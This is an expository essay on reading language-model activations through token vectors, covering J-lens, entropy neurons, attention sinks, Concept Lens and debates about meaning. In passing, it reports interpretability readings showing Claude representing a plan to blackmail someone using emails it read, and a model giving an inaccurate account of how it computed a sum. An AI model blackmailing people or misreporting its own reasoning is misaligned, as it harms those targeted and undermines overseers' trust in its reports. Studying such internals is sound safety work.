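Each $w_i$ is a unit-length vector of scores over the vocabulary, so moving $h$ one unit along the direction $r_i$ changes the token scores by a vector of length $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is close to zero, even a large move along $r_i$ barely changes any token's score.

In the smallest GPT-2, about the last dozen of the 768 singular values are close to zero. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found feed-forward units in the last layer that write almost only to the corresponding directions. These units' value vectors are unusually long. Training penalises large weights, so the units probably do something useful.

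Parts of an activation that have no effect on the token scores directly can still change the probabilities through the final normalisation. The toy model shows this if we add a third dimension in which all token vectors are zero, and divide each activation by its root mean square, as Llama 2 does. The activation (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives "apple" a probability of 45%. Changing the third component to 5 lowers that to 36%, although the order of the tokens stays the same. The added vector (0, 0, 5) scores zero on every token, so a token list for it would be blank. Most formulas for reading weights leave out normalisation, so they miss this effect.

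These units are called entropy neurons because they change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing one unit at a time at its average activation and measuring the change in the model's loss, with and without the normalisation's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made the change much smaller for six entropy neurons, but left it about the same for 100 random units.

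When the model reads 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy, it becomes very confident in the second half. Holding one entropy neuron at its average from the first half lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron normally limits the model's confidence, which does little harm when a prediction is right and helps when the model is confidently wrong. Similar neurons exist in Llama 2 7B and several other models, though their effects vary.

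Token frequency neurons, a related type of unit, do change the scores, raising or lowering every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A short list of top tokens would misrepresent them. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, so its top tokens would probably look like an arbitrary collection of rare words.

### The signal behind attention sinks

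Weak directions also matter in earlier layers. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" (256 of 5,120 in Llama 2 13B). Up to about halfway through the model, removing directions that are weak in both the input and output matrices did more damage than removing random ones.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. In that case, the head puts most of its weight on the first position, called an attention sink, which holds a marker that opens every text. In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward module in layer 3 adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector at this position, and the vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers.

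Cancedda confirmed the link by swapping the weak components of activations between texts, position by position. The first position has the same activation in every text, so the swap disturbed everything except the sink. The sharp extra damage from losing the dark directions disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda removed those components at the first position only.

If the dark directions are kept, the model can still predict fairly well without many of the others. Removing a different 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, so the probability of the correct token fell by about a quarter on (geometric) average. The strongest dark signal seems to help the model operate rather than carry a hidden idea, which is partly good news for token readings. But other tokens that attract a lot of attention also have large dark components, which point in different directions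 from the first token's, and their function is still unclear.

Someone who relies on token lists can at least measure this blind spot. The singular values show which directions are weak, so one can report how much of an activation lies in them. That gives a number but no label. Smallest-norm coefficients don't provide the label either. They equal

$$(U^+)^\top h = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(r_i^\top h)\,w_i$$

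so they divide by the singular values that ordinary scores multiply by. A dark signal could dominate these coefficients, but the tokens at the top wouldn't explain that it marks an attention sink.

The J-lens has weak directions of its own. If $\sigma_i$, $w_i$ and $r_i$ now come from the decomposition of J, then, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows,

$$v_t = J^\top u_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(w_i^\top u_t)\,r_i$$

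A direction that J shrinks contributes little to any token's J-lens vector. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens vectors in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are confined to a low-rank subspace, so the lens detects little of what lies outside that subspace.

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) later drew on Cancedda's method to filter text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text.

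### Concepts that need several tokens

A concept can strongly affect the output without having its own token. When Claude reads emails it could use for blackmail, the J-lens gives "black" and "ext", and a person has to guess the rest. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot". Adding the vectors of the pieces doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

Models do seem to assemble such pieces into a single representation. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) took 500 words that are single tokens and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They asked the model to remember the split word, and a sentence about the capital of France followed this request. From the activations on that sentence, they computed a vector for the word and compared it with the J-lens vectors of all 500 whole words. The right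 word ranked first 98.0–99.8% of the time across five models, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the vectors of the two pieces instead. They had tuned their method to match J-lens vectors, but had used other words to do so. The test can't cover a phrase like "black hole", which has no whole-word vector to compare with.

The obvious reply to missing concepts is a longer dictionary. The template lens of Gurnee and colleagues adds vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The average activation at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, then gives

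$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages and λ is a small constant. For Gaussian activations, this approximates an average derivative, by the same identity that links the J-lens to regression.

On 126 two-step prompts, the J-lens found fewer of the intermediate concepts as their names grew from one to four tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template lens's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

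With its longer dictionary, the template lens sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. The oracle lens removes the need to choose words by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into vectors. On the blackmail emails it gives "blackmail him by revealing". In Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases explain an average of 31% of the variance after all directions are rescaled to have equal variance. Because of this rescaling, the figure isn't comparable with the J-space's tenth.

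Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, builds a new dictionary for each prompt. It takes high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them, given the same prompt. It then computes a vector for each candidate, as in the split-word test, and compares it with the activation. They tested the method on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept, such as "black hole", without naming it. A concept counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any middle layer. The table gives averages over five models.

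| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept found | Concept found if added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens, 38,400 concepts | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures happen before scoring, because the right phrase never becomes a candidate. Even when tripled, the template lens's vocabulary covered only about a quarter of the concepts. In Concept Lens, the model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates, so it could work out "black hole" from the text. But the scores don't depend on how likely the model was to propose a phrase, and the ranking changed sharply when Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and swapped in an activation from another prompt.

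Interventions also support the readings. Replacing one concept's vector with another's brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens. With the template lens, the rate was 1.4–9.8%.

If a lens already exists, preparing Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B takes about 0.1 hours on an A100 GPU. Gong and colleagues put the template lens at 20–30 hours plus $1,500–$2,000 in fees, and the oracle lens at 2,000–4,000 hours for a single layer.

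### States between tokens

An activation can also lie between concepts that do have names. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) models the possible activations as a smooth curved surface and divides it into regions, one for each token, where that token has the highest score. The "expressibility gap" is the share of the surface where the top token leads the next by less than a threshold ε, and the theory predicts that this share is proportional to ε. Results from six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters fit a straight line closely, with slopes between 0.87 and 1.12 for a normalised version of the gap.

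These slopes describe how the gap grows with ε, not how much of a model's thinking falls between words. Almost any smooth distribution of activations should also produce a straight line. If leads of different sizes near zero are about equally common, the share below ε is proportional to ε, so random output vectors would probably pass the same test.

The vocabulary may still be able to express an idea when the top token has only a narrow lead. In the toy model, the activation (0.95, 0.32) scores 0.95 on both red and apple. Either word alone describes it poorly, but the two scores together determine it exactly, so the information is lost by keeping a single token or too short a list.

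Mabrok also proves a lower limit on the average error D when one token stands for each state:

$$D \ge c_k \left(\frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{M})}{V}\right)^{2/k}$$

Here $\text{vol}(\mathcal{M})$ is the volume of the surface, k is its dimension and $c_k$ is a constant. Mabrok estimates k at 1–3% of the model's width, or about 8 to 23 for the smallest GPT-2. With k = 20, halving this limit would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. Enlarging the dictionary is therefore an inefficient way to represent in-between states, and weighted combinations of tokens work better.

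Models may not use in-between states often, because from about layer 38, a mixture of two countries' embeddings gave an activation close to one country or the other. That is only one kind of mixture, though, and Mabrok's results don't show whether in-between states affect behaviour.

### Token vectors that mean little

Besides gaps in the vocabulary, a token's vector can itself be a bad label. If a token never occurs in the training data, as may be true of "SolidGoldMagikarp", the gradient for its output vector is always $p_t h$. Training therefore only pushes the vector away from typical last-layer activations until $p_t$ is negligible. Training doesn't control the token's score on an activation from a middle layer or on a vector from the weights.

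Such vectors can reach the top of a list by chance. Among 1,000 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the highest score on a unit activation is about 0.12. This is harmless when a relevant token scores 0.5, but in early layers, where J-lens scores have no strong peaks, a meaningless token could come first.

Well-trained tokens can cause similar trouble. A small set of words appeared near the top of the template lens's lists on many unrelated texts, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary, a fix they call effective but unprincipled. They also found J-lens readings they couldn't interpret, and don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts without a single token, or from content they failed to recognise.

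A word that has been filtered out can't appear even when it is relevant. Keeping only whole words would discard fragments like "phot", which Concept Lens uses as clues. Scaling all token vectors to length 1, as Concept Lens does for its final ranking, stops long vectors from ranking high on length alone, but it also raises the scores of short vectors that may contain very little learned information.

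### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations instead of taking them from the vocabulary. It could in principle have one direction for an attention sink and another for "prompt injection". But these directions don't come with labels. Someone has to train the autoencoder, and then a person or another model has to interpret each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most. Researchers also label features by the tokens they promote, but those labels have the same limits as the token vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ from one training run to the next.

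In an auditing test, Gurnee and colleagues had an AI agent judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The agent used J-lens readings from one layer, sparse autoencoder features, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences. A second model graded its answers and evidence out of ten. The agent did modestly better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. The test is small, but it gives no sign that sparse autoencoders, which take more compute, find more than the J-lens.

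The J-lens also roughly matched the natural-language autoencoders on four of the six transcripts. It fell behind on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. In one of these, Claude answered an English message in Russian, and the expected answer was that Claude represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The J-lens showed no Russian-specific tokens that early. The expected answers came from earlier results of the natural-language autoencoders, so the J-lens would lose points here even if the autoencoders' description was wrong.

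## What the approach assumes about meaning

The algebra behind a token list only gives each token a score. A researcher who sees "spider" at the top and concludes that the model is representing a spider is assuming that tokens are units of meaning, that a vector represents what it makes the model likely to say, that nearby vectors have similar meanings, that a label means the same thing in every model and language, and that patterns in text are enough to give a word its meaning. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute, and some methods don't need most of them.

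### Tokens as units of meaning

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but it has only one vector in each table. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied what such a vector contains. They worked with word2vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word a single vector whatever its context, and argued that the vector is a weighted sum over the senses:

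$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

The vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the sense vectors that training would have produced if every "tie" in the text had been labelled by sense. Each weight is that sense's share of the occurrences. The derivation starts from a model of text in which a topic vector $c$ changes slowly and the probability of word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c^\top v_w)$. In this model, a fixed linear map turns the average vector of a word's neighbours into the word's own vector. Clothing and sports contexts contribute to that average in proportion to their number, so the sense vectors combine in the same proportions.

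One test of this merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the vectors, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine similarity averaged 0.91 for GloVe and 0.72 for another type of word vector. With 30,000 pairs, GloVe's average fell to 0.77.

The sense vectors can't be recovered from their sum alone, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by looking for about 2,000 directions, which they call discourse atoms, from which they could rebuild every word vector using only a few per word. A direction for clothing then has to work for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". If atoms are better units of meaning than tokens, a token vector is already a mixture before anyone uses it to interpret an activation.

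Tokens can also divide meaning too finely. "Cat", "cats" and "Cat" are separate tokens with nearly the same meaning. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, counted 24,600 English whole-word tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and found that they reduce to 14,300 base words. They then tried to build the other forms by vector addition. The average difference between plural and singular embeddings gives a plural vector, and the embedding of "cat" plus this vector should work as "cats". To test how Llama 3 8B interprets such a sum, they put it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat the word. The table shows how often the model produced the intended word.

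| Change to the base word | Result is normally one token | Result is normally several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% | 30% |
| Past tense | 71% | 9% |
| Capital letter | 80% | 72% |
| Derived word, such as "walkable" | 31% | 0% |

The results for plurals rise to 96% and 56% if one also counts cases where the word becomes readable within the first ten layers. Derived words mostly fail, though the 31% figure comes from only 51 words.

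Reif and colleagues then replaced about 10,000 tokens with sums and trained only the shared vectors for plurals, tenses and so on. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it fell from 66.5 to 58.2. They had left out derived words and other sums that the model misinterpreted, so these results cover only the favourable cases. The additive pattern was also weaker in models with larger vocabularies, especially those with tied matrices. How closely word forms follow the pattern therefore depends partly on the tokenizer, not only on the language.

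Token lists can still be useful when individual tokens are ambiguous, because a reader can use several tokens to identify one meaning. If "tie" appears with "collar" and "jacket", it clearly refers to clothing. Sparse decomposition may make this harder, because it tends to drop the related words that show which sense is meant. In that case, a longer list of plain scores is more informative, despite its redundancy.

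### What a model is disposed to say

A J-lens vector is the direction that most increases a model's tendency to output a word. Treating that word as the content of an activation requires a further assumption, because what a model tends to output can differ from what it represents. For example, a model that is about to copy "spider" from its prompt may not be using any information about spiders. A model may also use information that it has no tendency to output.

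*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* answers the first worry with experiments on what else the vectors do. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer, which would not have happened if the vectors only made the model more likely to write those words.

A training experiment also supports this link. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They didn't train its behaviour in the uninterrupted situations, but that behaviour improved too. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-lens readings in those situations, and removing their directions largely undid the improvement.

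The second worry is harder to answer, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the same paper. The model read a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it gave "unacceptable", and "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens readings. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical constraint both times, because its next word fitted, so the question determined only whether the constraint's name was available for report.

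Gurnee and colleagues therefore separate verbalizable content from the rest of what a model represents. They interpret the verbalizable part through global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars first proposed for the brain. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Speech is one of these processes, so a disposition to put information into words is a convenient sign that the information is widely available, but it isn't what makes the information a representation.

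In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory, assess the comparison. They call the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a mechanistic version of the theory to test. Training did nothing explicit to create a workspace, and they think one emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. Anthropic invited their commentary and published it with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts and questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the research was still changing, so their assessment is well informed but not wholly independent.

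They also point out several differences from the brain:

- **Entry into the workspace.** In the brain, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity. Analyses added after their first draft show the J-space settling on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but they still want a test with stimuli of graded strength.
- **Capacity.** Human working memory holds three or four items, and the J-space appears to hold about 25 tokens. Several of these probably describe the same thing. Holding a concept in mind makes the model's arithmetic only moderately worse.
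- **Anatomy.** Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing.
- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain regions sustain a conscious state. A transformer runs through its layers once per token, though the text it writes does feed back into it.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entry into the workspace, whereas Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Token lists can be interpreted without settling that question, but interpreting them requires caution about self-knowledge. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, though they don't consider this well documented. If they are right,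 a clear list of intermediate words could accurately show what the model can report but omit the process that produced the answer.

### Distances between vectors

It is natural to say that "red" and "apple" are related because their vectors point in similar directions. But a model's scores depend only on inner products between token vectors and activations, and one can change both together without changing any score. For any invertible matrix P,

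$$u_t^\top h = (P u_t)^\top (P^{-\top} h)$$

In the toy model with red, round and apple, let P replace each token vector (x, y) with (x + y, y). The new vectors are (1, 0) for red, (1, 1) for round and (1.4, 0.6) for apple. The matching change turns the activation (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, −0.2). Its scores are still 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, but every angle between token vectors is different:

| Pair | Original cosine | Cosine after the change | Cosine with a corrected inner product, before and after |
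|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Red and apple | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Round and apple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The nearest neighbour of "apple" has changed from "red" to "round", although the two models behave identically. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* likewise points out that, for J-lens vectors, only their inner products with changes in the activation are intrinsic to the model.

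Normalisation offers a partial defence, because inside the residual stream it rules out nearly all such changes except rotations, which preserve angles. At the output, two freedoms remain. One comes from the learned factors that rescale each coordinate after the final normalisation. Let g be the list of these factors, $\hat h$ the activation before the rescaling, and ∘ multiplication entry by entry. Then

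$$u_t^\top (g \circ \hat h) = (g \circ u_t)^\top \hat h$$

so one can move the factors into the output matrix. The model's predictions are the same either way, but the angles between its output vectors generally are not. A researcher who loads the matrix from a file and compares its rows will therefore get angles that depend on where the software happens to store these factors. The study of J-lens vectors avoids this by always moving them into the output vectors first.

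The other freedom is to add the same vector to every row of the output matrix. This shifts all the scores by an equal amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the angles do. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity.

In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a more general solution in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the change of coordinates behind it:

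$$g_t = A(u_t - \bar u), \qquad \ell = A^{-\top} h$$

Any invertible A and any constant vector $\bar u$ leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so choosing between them takes a further principle. Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, correspond to perpendicular directions. They arrive at an inner product that uses the covariance Σ of the output vectors across the vocabulary:

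$$\langle x, y\rangle = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

If P changes the token vectors, it also changes their covariance to $P\Sigma P^\top$, and the two effects cancel. If one skips the subtraction of the average, Σ is proportional to the frame operator S. The corrected inner product of two tokens is then proportional to $u_s^\top S^{-1} u_t$, which is the score of one token's dual vector on the other token. The last column of the table uses this version. (With the average subtracted, three tokens in two dimensions always end up equally far apart, so the toy model could show nothing.)

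A measure that doesn't depend on coordinates can still be the wrong measure of meaning. Let C be the covariance of activations over a large set of texts. The quantity $u_s^\top C\, u_t$ also stays the same under every P. It is the covariance of the two tokens' scores, so two tokens count as similar if their scores tend to rise and fall in the same contexts. The measure of Park and colleagues instead depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains, and gives a rare fragment as much weight as a common word. There is no reason to expect the two measures to rank neighbours alike.

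*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the proposal by Park and colleagues as an attempt to define an inner product that captures meaning. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the wider idea that concepts correspond to directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A claim that two tokens are close is therefore incomplete until one specifies which changes of coordinates should preserve the distance.

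### The same label in another model or language

"Pain" means bread in French. If one vocabulary item serves both languages, then by the argument of Arora and colleagues its vector is a mixture of the vectors for the two senses, in proportions that depend on the training text. Suppose two models have the same vector for the English sense and the same vector for the French sense, and that these two vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. If the English sense accounts for 90% of occurrences in one model's training text and 50% in the other's, the models' vectors for "pain" have a cosine similarity of only 0.78, even though both models represent each sense identically.

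For most words the mismatch is probably smaller. Tables of word similarities from different language models agree quite well, and shuffling the labels removes the agreement. Researchers disagree more about what it means when English tokens appear in readings of text in other languages.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) began this debate with evidence that Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, passes through English-like states when it works in other languages. One version of the test adds up, for each language, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct answer. In a translation from Turkish to French, for example, the middle layers might favour the English word before later layers favour the French one.

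Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether different ways of measuring this agree. In translations that didn't involve English, Llama 2 still gave English words a fairly high probability. Aya 23, a more multilingual model, did so less, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, less still. They then moved to exam questions in ten languages other than English and applied three methods to the same activations:

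- With the logit lens, they generated a short continuation from a middle layer and let a classifier identify its language. English was prominent, especially in models trained mainly on English.
- The tuned lens gave much more weight to the language of the question. Its training to reproduce the final output may explain this.
- The third method doesn't use the output matrix. It describes the activations on texts in each language by a Gaussian distribution, then calculates which distribution a new activation most likely came from. It found less English than the logit lens, and the difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

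The third method isn't a reliable standard either. In the most multilingual models, it sometimes gave the correct language less probability than a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. For the two models with published training checkpoints, the logit lens and the Gaussian method rarely agreed on the leading language at any stage of training. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing. They can't determine which method is most accurate, because there is no independently known right answer to compare the results with. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

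The activation may hold a concept that belongs to no language, with the output matrix introducing the English. A vector for the idea of a flower should score well on "flower", "fleur" and "Blume". In a vocabulary built mainly from English text, "flower" is more likely to be a whole token, while the tokenizer may split its equivalents into fragments. "Flower" could then rank first among the tokens in a Turkish conversation without the model having translated anything. Experiments that change activations fit this explanation. Bayazit and colleagues cite work by Dumas and colleagues that partly separated the language of the output from its content. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations changed the model's answers about the language, but it kept writing in Spanish.

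Some models depend on English in what they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that translate a task into English before planning. In a test on four models, removing the translation tool made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages, roughly in proportion to how much each model had relied on the tool. This result appeared only after correcting for length. Before the correction, removing the tool seemed to help every model. Instructions to reason in the task's own language had almost no effect, and the agents followed them less than 1% of the time. But an agent could explicitly translate a task into English without its activations being in English, or the reverse.

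### Meaning from patterns of use

All these vectors come largely from statistics about which words occur together. The idea that such statistics capture meaning is called the distributional hypothesis, and researchers usually trace it to the linguist J. R. Firth's work in the 1950s. Around 1990, latent semantic analysis applied it by factoring a table of words and documents. Word2vec and GloVe later learned from how often words appear near each other.

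Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the idea to models that predict the next token. They start with a table with a row for every token and a column for every context. Each entry is 1 if the token follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average from its entries. Under simplifying assumptions, training makes the token vectors and the context vectors converge in direction to the factors of this table's singular value decomposition. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", which has no category labels, the first factor separates plants from animals and the second mostly separates mammals from other animals.

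The underlying theorem assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but the language models discussed here have fewer dimensions than tokens. If the table has more factors than the model has dimensions, some factors must be dropped. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, in a simplified setting, models learn the strongest factors first during training, so those may be the ones that are kept.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain particular shapes. Word embedding models approximately factor a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

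$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Each eigenvector of M, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

Take the four seasons, and suppose that the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

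$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & -0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 & 0.3 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.3 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & -0.2 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvector has the same value for every season and disappears when we subtract their average. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1.2. Used as coordinates, they put winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn, so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The circle arises because each entry in the table depends only on how far apart two seasons are.

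The same argument predicts a circle for the twelve months and a rippled curve for years, which don't repeat. The predictions match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model, though the proof covers only the word vectors. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, the months still formed a circle, provided the vectors didn't have too many dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, that also affects many other words. January and February both occur with "snow", for example, so their vectors can end up close even if they never share a sentence.

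If the similarity between months depends only on the distance between them, renaming every month as the next one leaves all the similarities unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the circle alone doesn't determine which point is January. Links to words such as "snow" can determine it, but "snow" is itself defined by its links to other words.

This is a small version of the grounding objection. Stevan Harnad raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller describe an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus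 can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn it from the form of text alone.

Mollo and Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that grounding covers several things. The central one is reference, which is how an internal state can be about something in the world. On their account, a state refers to spiders if it carries information about spiders and has the function of doing so, because selection or learning favoured it for carrying that information. This requires neither a body nor senses. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world, and training on human feedback can supply the function when it rewards accurate answers.

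The weak point is that next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, including false text, so a state may have the function of tracking what people write about spiders rather than spiders themselves. A state that tracks one usually tracks the other, and it is hard to think of an experiment on vectors alone that would separate them. Language models partly match image classifiers that never processed text, which suggests that word statistics and photographs share some structure, as one would expect if text carries information about the world. But a match in structure is not the same as reference, as the renamed months show. Many newer models also train on images, so the objection to learning from text alone doesn't apply to them in its original form.

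### What each use requires

Few practical methods need all of these assumptions.

| Use | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from a token list | Tokens, singly or together, can pick out the concept, and later layers use the vector in keeping with the word's meaning |
| Ruling a concept out because it isn't on the list | The model would be disposed to say any concept it uses |
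| Finding neighbours by cosine similarity, or averaging similar tokens as GEAR does | Distances in the chosen coordinates reflect similarity of meaning |
| Carrying vectors or messages between models | Most shared labels have similar roles in both models |
| Concluding that a model understands a word | Patterns of use, perhaps with feedback, are enough for meaning |

The second of these is the least safe, since the adjective experiment is a direct counterexample. Transfer between models tolerates more exceptions. A map fitted to tens of thousands of tokens can still work despite a few words like "pain", though a J-Comm message of 32 tokens per position has less room for error. The grounding objection hardly affects someone who reads token lists, because they already know what a spider is and only need the model to use the vector roughly as people use the word.

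Steering assumes the least about meaning. If adding a vector makes a model write about dogs, the steering works, whatever the vector represents. But the rule "add the token's own vector" can select different interventions in equivalent models. In the toy model, red's vector is (1, 0), and adding it raises the scores of red, round and apple by 1, 0 and 0.8. In the changed coordinates, red's vector is still (1, 0), but adding it raises the scores by 1, 1 and 1.4. Adding red's dual vector changes them by 0.68, −0.24 and 0.40 in both versions. Whichever rule one uses to choose a direction, measuring its effects in the model itself is enough to justify using that direction.
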